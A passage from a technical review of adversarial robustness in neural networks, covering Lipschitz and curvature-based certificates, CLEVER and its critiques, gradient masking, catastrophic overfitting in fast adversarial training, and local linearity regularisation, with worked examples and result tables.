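The best evidence for the curvature hypothesis is a direct check on 50 facts and 50 stubborn hallucinations, all of which Llama-3-8B gave with a probability above 80 percent. The score correlated with $\lambda_{\max}$ at 0.855, and $\lambda_{\max}$ was on average 2.5 times as large for the hallucinations as for the facts. This supports the score as a rough indicator of curvature for one model and one set of questions, but it does not validate the bound. The paper also acknowledges that rare but true facts may look like hallucinations because models memorise them too. The section "Attribution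 patching inside language models" covers gradient estimates that researchers can compare directly with the true change in output.

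## From gradients to a guaranteed safe distance

Saliency maps and Jacobian norms describe only the inputs where they are computed, but a guarantee has to cover every input within some distance. Attacks can't provide that guarantee, because a successful attack shows only that the safe distance is smaller than the perturbation it found, and a failed attack may have been too weak. A *certificate* is a lower bound on the safe distance, so no perturbation within it changes the predicted class.

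### The margin divided by the largest gradient

The length of the first DeepFool step is the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. This overestimates the distance to the decision boundary if the gradient grows enough between the input and the boundary. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved that dividing the margin by the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball around the input gives a guaranteed safe distance.

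Let $c$ be the predicted class, $j$ any other class, and $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ the difference between their logits. As with integrated gradients, adding up the slopes along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ leaves no remainder:

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt.$$

By Hölder's inequality, each dot product is at least $-\|\nabla g(x+t\delta)\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$. If $L_j$ is the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ in the ball of radius $R$ around $x$, then for every $\delta$ in that ball

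$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p.$$

Class $c$ therefore stays ahead of $j$ as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is below both $g(x)/L_j$ and $R$, since $L_j$ may not hold outside the ball. The guarantee for all classes is the smallest of these distances. A larger ball permits a longer distance but can only increase $L_j$, so Hein and Andriushchenko choose the $R$ that gives the best result:

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_q},\ R\right\}.$$

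For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so $\alpha$ is the exact distance to the boundary. The toy classifier's margin is linear, so its certificate at $(1,1)$ is 0.447 in $\ell_2$ and 1/3 in $\ell_\infty$.

The formula uses the gradient of the difference between two logits, because raising both logits equally does not affect the decision. It also takes the maximum gradient norm over a region around the input instead of over the whole input space. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes. Those sharp transitions would make its global Lipschitz constant large, so a certificate based on that constant would guarantee only a small distance, even for images far from the transitions.

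### A worked example

Suppose a margin is 2 and its gradient has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.5 at the input. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is $2/1.5 = 1.33$. If the gradient norm can reach 4 nearby, the guaranteed distance is only $2/4 = 0.5$.

A limit on curvature can give a better guarantee. If the Hessian's norm is at most 3 in the region, the remainder at distance $r$ is at most $\tfrac12\cdot 3r^2$, so the margin cannot reach zero before

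$$1.5r + 1.5r^2 = 2,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.76$. The same limit also implies a Lipschitz constant, because the gradient norm at distance $r$ is at most $1.5 + 3r$. With the best choice of ball, Hein and Andriushchenko's formula then guarantees 0.60. This is less than 0.76 because the formula assumes the steepest possible slope along the whole path, while the curvature argument lets the slope increase gradually.

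| Known in addition to the margin of 2 | Distance | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm 1.5 at the input | 1.33 | no |
| Lipschitz constant 4 | 0.50 | yes |
| Gradient norm 1.5 and curvature at most 3, used as a Lipschitz bound | 0.60 | yes |
| Gradient norm 1.5 and curvature at most 3, used to bound the remainder | 0.76 | yes |

No method could guarantee a safe distance greater than 0.76 from these facts alone, because the function $2 - 1.5t - 1.5t^2$ fits all of them and reaches zero at $t \approx 0.76$. Here $t$ is the distance moved in one fixed direction.

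The hard part is finding the largest gradient norm in a ball of radius $R$. Hein and Andriushchenko bound this norm for networks with one hidden layer and a softplus activation. Within the ball, the input to a hidden unit with weight vector $u$ changes by at most $R\|u\|_2$, which gives upper and lower bounds on the unit's slope. The squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of hidden units, so they use the largest possible slopes in the positive terms and the smallest in the negative ones. The resulting constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones. The approach works in principle for more layers, but the computation grows quickly because it requires treating nearly every path through the network separately.

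### CLEVER: estimating the maximum from samples

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimated the largest gradient norm from random samples, which is feasible for networks of any depth. They called the resulting score CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness.

To score an image against one target class, the method draws 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image. It computes the gradient norm of the logit difference at each point and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times, which requires 512,000 gradients. The largest of the 500 maxima is probably still below the true maximum over the ball.

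To estimate the shortfall, Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. They chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end, as the gradient norm does:

$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right]\quad\text{for } y<a.$$

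Here $b$ and $c$ set the scale and shape of the distribution, and $a$ is the largest value it allows. The method fits all three to the 500 maxima and uses $a$ as the Lipschitz constant. The score is the smaller of 5 and the margin divided by $a$.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the size of the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network predict a chosen class. A valid certificate cannot exceed the size of a successful attack. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances for a random target class and for the runner-up class, which is usually the easiest target. A bounded ReLU is a ReLU with a cap on its output. The last two networks classify ImageNet photographs.

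| Network | Score, random target | Attack, random target | Score, runner-up | Attack, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 1.227 | 2.005 | 0.987 | 1.504 |
| MNIST, 7 layers, bounded ReLU | 2.565 | 1.923 | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.597 | 0.673 | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.146 | 0.372 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.134 | 0.212 |
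| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 0.234 | 0.287 |

For most networks the score was below the attack distance but within the same order of magnitude, a good result for a method that runs no attack. A 1996 method that samples slopes between pairs of random points did much worse. For the 7-layer MNIST network with random targets, it estimated a safe distance of 9.6, nearly five times the attack distance. Its estimate was too large because slopes along random lines are far smaller than the gradient norm, which is also why random noise does less damage than an attack.

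The same experiments show that CLEVER is not a lower bound. In five of the 33 average $\ell_2$ comparisons, the score exceeded the attack distance, so for at least some of those images an attack succeeded inside the supposedly safe distance. For Inception-v3, this happened for up to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues point out that the score was only slightly too high in these cases. A small overestimate is acceptable in an estimate but not in a certificate, which must hold every time.

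The fitted reverse Weibull distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for nearly all images. But the test checks only whether the distribution matches the sampled maxima, so it cannot detect a steep region that no sample reached.

The method also computes almost no gradients within the distance that it reports as safe. It samples points uniformly from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 5 around the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions more than 99.99 percent of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1 percent of its radius. Nearly all the samples are therefore about 5 away from the image, while the average CIFAR-10 scores range from 0.05 to 0.62.

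### The staircase objection

Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM, objected that sampling gradients has the same weakness as testing with attacks. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, takes an ordinary vulnerable network and first rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x\rceil}{255}.$$

Rounding the input barely changes the image or the network's vulnerability, but it makes the network's output flat except at the jumps between rounded values. Every gradient CLEVER samples is therefore almost certainly zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

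CLEVER assumes that the function has a Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The function then has a finite but very large Lipschitz constant, and narrow enough ramps make it arbitrarily unlikely that any sample lands on one. For a large image, the ramps must be extremely narrow, because the gradient at a sample is nonzero if even one of the sample's values falls on a ramp. With 512,000 samples of a 224 by 224 colour image, the expected number of values on a ramp drops below one only if the ramps cover less than about one part in 77 billion of each coordinate's range. Ramps this narrow are mathematically possible, which is enough for a counterexample.

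Goodfellow adds that computers round every number, so any function they evaluate is either constant or changes in jumps. For example, a computer can round the gradient of a saturated sigmoid unit to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such designers can keep the rounding step when running the network but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier by reducing each colour channel to 3 bits or applying JPEG compression. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with bit reduction and 0.115 with JPEG compression,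 so neither step made the network look more robust.

This answers the staircase example only because the evaluator knows where the staircase is. Training can also produce small gradients surrounded by steep regions, as "Training networks to be locally linear" describes, and then the evaluator has no separate operation to replace. The reply also doesn't explain why the original scores exceeded the size of successful attacks on networks with no rounding step.

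*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduces a second-order score, calculated with the same quadratic equation that gave 0.76 in the worked example. The inputs are the gradient at the image and an estimate of the largest Hessian norm, based on samples. On a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, this score was higher than the original for 82 percent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 percent when the target was random. The second-order score requires an upper limit on curvature instead of on the gradient, and sampling cannot guarantee that limit either.

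A sampled maximum gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. The margin divided by the largest sampled gradient norm is therefore an upper limit on the distance the Lipschitz method could certify with that ball. If that distance is too small to be useful, calculating the constant more exactly will not help. Proving that a network is safe requires an upper limit on the constant, which samples cannot provide without a separate limit on how fast the gradient changes between them. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise lists CLEVER as an estimate that yields no formal certificate.

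### Bounding every entry of the Jacobian

A valid upper limit has to be computed from the weights. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) computes a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the Jacobian that hold throughout a ball of inputs. It first uses an existing method to bound the input to every hidden unit. If these bounds show that a ReLU stays on or off throughout the ball, its slope is fixed at 1 or 0. Otherwise, the slope could be either. The algorithm then works backwards through the layers, bounding the derivatives of the output with respect to each layer.

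Treating the layers one at a time gives loose bounds because it ignores cancellation. Suppose a pixel feeds two first-layer units with weight 1, and both stay on throughout the ball. They feed the same second-layer unit with weights 3 and −2, and that unit's slope is between 0 and 1. Taken separately, the first path contributes between 0 and 3 and the second between −2 and 0, so their sum appears to lie between −2 and 3. But both paths are multiplied by the same second-layer slope, so the true range is 0 to 1. RecurJac finds this range by merging units whose slopes are constant throughout the ball into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a shallower network, and then repeating the process.

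The resulting local Lipschitz constants were up to 100 times smaller than those from Fast-Lip, an earlier method without this recursion. Fast-Lip gives useful certificates only for networks with fewer than four layers. RecurJac is slower than Fast-Lip by a factor of at most the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable even for relatively large networks.

The bounds are still not exact, and exact ones are probably impractical to compute for large networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing the exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The paper also describes a later method that combines Jacobian bounds with repeated splitting of the problem and comes close to exact results on networks somewhat larger than exact solvers can handle.

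### Bounding the remainder

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, limit the curvature instead. Finding the nearest point $y$ on the boundary $g(y)=0$ is hard because $g$ is not convex, and a search may settle on a point that is not the nearest. They therefore drop the constraint and add a multiple of $g$ to the objective:

$$d(\eta) = \min_y\left[\tfrac12\|y-x\|_2^2 + \eta\,g(y)\right].$$

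On the boundary the second term is zero, so $d(\eta)$ cannot exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Any $\eta$ that makes $d(\eta)$ positive therefore gives a certificate. The minimum must also be computed reliably. The first term has curvature 1 in every direction, so if the curvature of $g$ never falls below $-K$, the whole expression is convex for $\eta$ between 0 and $1/K$, and ordinary gradient descent finds the global minimum. For the quadratic function in the worked example, the best $\eta$ is about 0.2, and the certificate is again 0.76.

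If the minimum lies on the boundary, it is the closest adversarial example and the certificate is exact. For MNIST networks that Singla and Feizi trained to have low curvature, this happened for 44 percent of test images with a two-layer network, 23 percent with a three-layer network and 20 percent with a four-layer network. After ordinary training, it happened for about 2 percent of images with a two-layer network and almost never with deeper ones.

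The certificate also needs a valid $K$. Singla and Feizi write the Hessian as a sum with one term per hidden layer and bound each term using the norms of the weight matrices. As with Lipschitz constants, the bound from multiplying norms gets looser as the network gets deeper. The table compares their average certificates with those of CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. All layers have 1,024 units.

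| Layers | Singla and Feizi, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | Singla and Feizi, curvature penalty | CROWN, curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

For four-layer networks with ordinary training, the curvature certificate is almost useless. Adding a curvature penalty during training made the guaranteed distance more than 200 times larger and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method is therefore better suited to networks trained with this penalty than to existing ones. It also requires smooth activation functions, except in a special version for two-layer ReLU networks.

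Sharifi and Fazlyab tighten the curvature bound by splitting each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. If the activation's slope lies between 0 and $\beta$, they subtract a line of slope $\beta/2$, leaving a remainder with slope between $-\beta/2$ and $\beta/2$. The linear parts merge with the weight matrices, so the method can take the norm of the merged matrix instead of multiplying separate norms, which accounts for cases where one layer amplifies a direction that the next suppresses. In a small two-layer example, the computed Lipschitz constant fell only from 6.22 to 6.08, but even modest improvements can save a lot of computation when the method splits the input region into boxes.

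For the quadrotor controller, the tightened bounds nearly halved both the number of boxes and the running time compared with multiplying norms. LipSDP, a more computationally demanding optimisation method, roughly halved both again, to 0.46 million boxes and 181 seconds. Sharifi and Fazlyab's method also proved that the quadrotor would avoid two obstacles over ten time steps, while a method using only Lipschitz constants ran out of memory.

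Splitting is practical because the quadrotor controller has only six inputs. Halving a box along every coordinate gives 64 smaller boxes for the quadrotor but $2^{784}$ for an MNIST digit. For images, the bound has to be tight enough without much splitting.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work avoids the problem of measuring a Lipschitz constant by fixing it in advance. The tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), *Lipschitz Thinking*, describes networks in which no layer can lengthen a difference between two inputs, for example because every weight matrix is orthogonal. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L = 1$, and its $\ell_2$ certificate is

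$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor of $\sqrt 2$ is needed because the winning logit can fall while the runner-up rises. Computing the certificate requires one run of the network and no gradients.

Training must then produce large margins, because a small Lipschitz constant guarantees only a short distance if the margin is tiny. A large margin is not enough by itself, as Brau and colleagues show with one CIFAR-10 image for which the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified distance of about 0.24 for the same kind of image.

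These networks used to lose a lot of accuracy on large datasets, and making them bigger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to image classifiers with billions of parameters. It replaces convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain, with orthogonal matrices and shifts that move values between neighbouring positions without changing their size. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz certificates to networks that label every pixel, with almost no extra computation. Its bounds are pessimistic because they allow for output changes that no permitted input change could cause.

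A correct theorem can still give a false certificate if the software computes the Lipschitz constant wrongly. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one widely used certifier found serious flaws. In one case, the certifier approved a model as robust on 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A common algorithm for computing a matrix norm also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the safe distance. CLEVER can make the same kind of error, but for matrix norms, a method that approaches the true value from above removes it.

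*Randomized smoothing* avoids analysing the network altogether. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the top two classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified $\ell_2$ distance is

$$\frac{s}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With $s = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this too is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, because the noise smooths the classifier by a known amount.

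Sampling can support a guarantee here because the certificate depends on averages. The likely error of an estimated average is bounded for any classifier, whereas samples can always miss a maximum. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Each prediction also requires many runs of the network.

Lipschitz certificates are not yet useful for large transformers. Attention's mixing weights depend on products of the inputs, so its output can change faster and faster as the inputs grow, and no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. A finite constant exists within any bounded region, so Hein and Andriushchenko's argument still applies there, but a tight bound is hard to compute for a network with many layers. Some researchers have replaced attention with similar operations that have a global Lipschitz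 constant, but Brau and colleagues still know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Research has certified only parts of language models. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the error of approximate copies of transformer blocks. It proves local Lipschitz bounds for selected feedforward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model, but has to assume the Lipschitz property for whole blocks. *WARP* (2026) repairs errors in language transformers by changing an inner layer, and certifies a distance around the vector that enters that layer. The certificate does not limit how far a change in the text or its embeddings could move that vector. Certificates for text edits need a different measure of distance, which the section "Replacing a character or token in text" covers.

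## Training networks to be locally linear

Singla and Feizi's certificates became useful only after they trained their networks to have low curvature. Other researchers train for much the same property without trying to prove robustness. They want a network's output to change little near each image, and they want the gradient to predict that change well enough for an attack that uses little compute to find the worst perturbation. Training only for small gradients can miss both goals, because the gradient at an image can be tiny while the loss a short distance away is large.

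### Penalising the input gradient

The oldest method adds the size of the input gradient to the loss. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced it in 1991 as *double backpropagation*, to help networks generalise, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) took it up as a defence against attacks. Training minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

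averaged over the training images, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To adjust the weights $\theta$, the training program needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to them:

$$\nabla_\theta \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,\nabla_x\ell.$$

The program runs one backward pass to get the input gradient, then runs a second backward pass through the entire computation, including every operation in the first backward pass. This avoids writing out the matrix of mixed second derivatives, which is far too large.

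A cheaper version, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), replaces the second pass with a finite difference. It computes the gradient once, holds its direction $d$ fixed, and measures how much the loss rises over a short step of length $h$:

$$\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h} = \|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2 + \frac{R(hd)}{h}.$$

This needs only ordinary backpropagation. The quotient also includes some of the remainder, and the paper reports that this error contributes to robustness.

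Training can shrink a pure gradient penalty without making the toy classifier more robust. Smaller weights reduce both the penalty and the sensitivity, but the penalty also shrinks when the margin grows so large that the softmax saturates. If both weights grow tenfold, the loss gradient's length at $(1,1)$ falls from 0.60 to 0.001 and the ordinary loss also falls, so both parts of the training objective improve. Yet an $\ell_\infty$ change of 1 still switches the class and now raises the loss by 20, while the linear bound is 0.0014.

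### Defences that hide the gradient

This is gradient masking, and in 2018 it was common among published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network. Seven relied on masking caused by the defence's own design, which the paper calls *obfuscated gradients*. Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so a single gradient described only one random draw. Others put the image through a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded as it was propagated back.

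One of the seven, *thermometer encoding*, was based directly on the linear explanation of adversarial examples. It is meant to break a network's linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of about 8 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by keeping the encoding in the forward pass but using a smooth approximation in the backward pass, much as Weng and colleagues later did for rounding in their defence of CLEVER. The attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone kept 47 percent, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

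For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. A defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs had kept 32.8 percent accuracy in its designers' strongest test, and this attack reduced that to zero. Of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, six failed completely and one failed partly. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

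Masking leaves signs that an evaluator can look for. A one-step attack may work better than a multi-step one, although the multi-step attack should be stronger. Attacks that use no gradients may work better than those that do. Raising the limit on the perturbation may not raise the success rate. An attack with no limit may still fail on some images, which should be impossible.

### Catastrophic overfitting

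One-step adversarial training can produce gradient masking unintentionally, because a strongly negative Taylor remainder at the FGSM step lowers the training loss just as a smaller gradient does.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the result *catastrophic overfitting*. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero. FGSM training takes much less computation than PGD training, and they were trying to make it work by starting the step from a random point in the allowed box instead of from the image. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 brightness levels (8/255 of the pixel range), tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

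| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the image, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, step of 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
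| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

The two networks with no robustness have clean accuracy as high as any, so clean accuracy can't be used to detect the failure. The robustness of the successful runs looks real, though. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues computed the exact share of digits that stay correctly classified under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel. It was 96.8 percent after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7 percent after PGD training.

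They suggested that the random start works because it exposes the network to perturbations from all over the box, while plain FGSM produces only corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by restricting PGD training to corners. Accuracy under attack was 50.6 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for ordinary PGD training, so the variety of perturbations does not explain why the random start helps.

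Their explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. After clipping to the box, a 10-level step from a random point typically produces a perturbation as long as a 7-level step from the image. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a 7-level step and no random start reached 45.4 percent, against 45.6 percent with the random start. This fits the quadratic bound on the Taylor remainder, which falls by nearly a quarter when the step is an eighth shorter.

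A random start therefore postpones the collapse without removing its cause. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, it raised the largest workable $\varepsilon$ from 6 levels to 9, but accuracy under PGD fell to zero again at 10 levels. The collapse also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed it from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

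### Gradients that stop agreeing inside the box

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly when the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. To measure how nearly this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion define *gradient alignment* as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the box around it:

$$\mathbb E_{x,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

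It is 1 when the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 when they are at right angles.

They tracked this number while training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and an $\varepsilon$ of 8 levels. For the first 20 or so epochs (passes through the training data), PGD never raised the average loss more than 5 percent above the FGSM loss, so one linear step was almost as effective as many. Around epoch 23, accuracy fell from 40.1 percent to zero under PGD and jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 percent under FGSM. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. FGSM accuracy was now about as high as clean accuracy, so the training attack had become harmless and the network was in effect training on clean images.

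A much smaller network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, collapsed in the same way, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion could see how. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, the ReLUs behind this filter were mostly off, so they contributed little to the gradient, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. These ReLUs are like the switched-off unit at $(1, 2.1)$ in the first section, but spread across a whole image. Setting the filter to zero brought alignment back up from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

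Their remedy, *GradAlign*, adds a penalty of one minus the alignment to the FGSM training loss. They compared it with two older penalties. One is the squared gradient norm. The other is *curvature regularisation*, a method from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that penalises

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x+\delta)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

with $\delta$ here the FGSM step. To first order, this difference is the Hessian times $\delta$, so the penalty measures curvature along the direction of attack.

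| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 8 levels | Accuracy under PGD, $\varepsilon$ = 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + gradient norm penalty | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM + curvature penalty | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

At 8 levels, any of the three penalties prevents the collapse. At 16 levels, the gradient norm penalty gave very different results from run to run, and even two-step PGD training sometimes collapsed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to its use of only the gradient's direction, not its length. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it too needs double backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, the GradAlign networks kept 44.5 percent accuracy at 8 levels and 20.6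 percent at 16, so the PGD figures for the larger perturbation somewhat overstate the networks' robustness.

A shorter perturbation can't explain the results on ImageNet. FGSM training did not collapse there at 2 or 4 levels. At 6 levels, the version with the random start collapsed and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. These were single runs.

High alignment also does not guarantee an accurate linear estimate. The toy classifier's gradient points along $(2,-1)$ at every input, so its alignment is 1 for any $\varepsilon$, even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where its linear estimate is far too small.

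### Penalising the remainder itself

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, had already gone after the remainder directly. Their *local linearity measure* is the largest gap between the loss and its linear estimate anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|.$$

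A bound on the true change follows in one line. The change $\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)$ is the linear estimate plus the remainder, and no remainder in the box exceeds $\gamma$, so

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \le |\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x) \le \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

For the toy classifier at $(1,1)$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, the linear bound is 0.807 and $\gamma$ is 1.007. Their sum, 1.814, equals the true worst-case rise in loss because the same step attains both values.

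For a real network nobody knows $\gamma$ exactly. Qin and colleagues search for the maximum by gradient ascent, and a search can miss it, so the computed sum is not a certificate. It works well as a training signal, however. Their *local linearity regularisation* minimises

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^*\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)|,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation with the largest gap that the search finds. Since the method needs a smooth loss, they used softplus activations.

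Before training with the penalty, they measured $\gamma$ in networks given ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 levels and different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was on the order of 10, and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was about a hundred times smaller, and accuracy was 46 percent. The collapse with few steps is catastrophic overfitting, which appears here as a large Taylor remainder. A loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability below 0.0001, so an error of that size made the linear estimate useless over this distance in the collapsed networks.

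The second penalty term turns out to be partly redundant. For the softmax loss, Qin and colleagues show that

$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\big(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+e\big)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The softmax loss curves as the logits change, so a perturbation that shifts the logits enough to matter also leaves a remainder. Training with the $\gamma$ term alone and a two-step search gave 44.5 percent accuracy under their strongest attack, where two-step adversarial training gave zero. The gradient term still helped on ImageNet.

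| Training | Data and $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 85.1% | 48.8% |
| Curvature regularisation | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 84.3% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity regularisation | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 86.8% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | ImageNet, 4 levels | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Local linearity regularisation, 2 steps | ImageNet, 4 levels | 72.7% | 47.0% |
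| Adversarial training, 30 steps | ImageNet, 16 levels | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Local linearity regularisation, 10 steps | ImageNet, 16 levels | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4 levels on ImageNet, training took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, moving from a weaker attack to the strongest one reduced accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for the linearised network and 5.6 for the adversarially trained one. The linearised network's smaller drop is what one would expect if a few gradient steps already find nearly the worst perturbation. The figure for curvature regularisation comes from Qin and colleagues' own retraining with softplus. The originally published curvature-regularised network had only 37.6 percent accuracy under the same attack.

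The method brought no improvement against perturbations of 16 levels and considerably reduced clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect that perturbations of this size are too large, since the attacked photographs contained visible parts of objects from other classes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubt that linearity regularisation beats well-tuned adversarial training. Their two-step PGD training did not collapse at 8 levels and reached 48.4 percent, while Qin and colleagues reported 44.5 percent for a larger network. The comparison is rough because the test attacks differed, but it suggests that the zero for two-step training depends on details such as step size and learning-rate schedule.

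### Enlarging the linear regions

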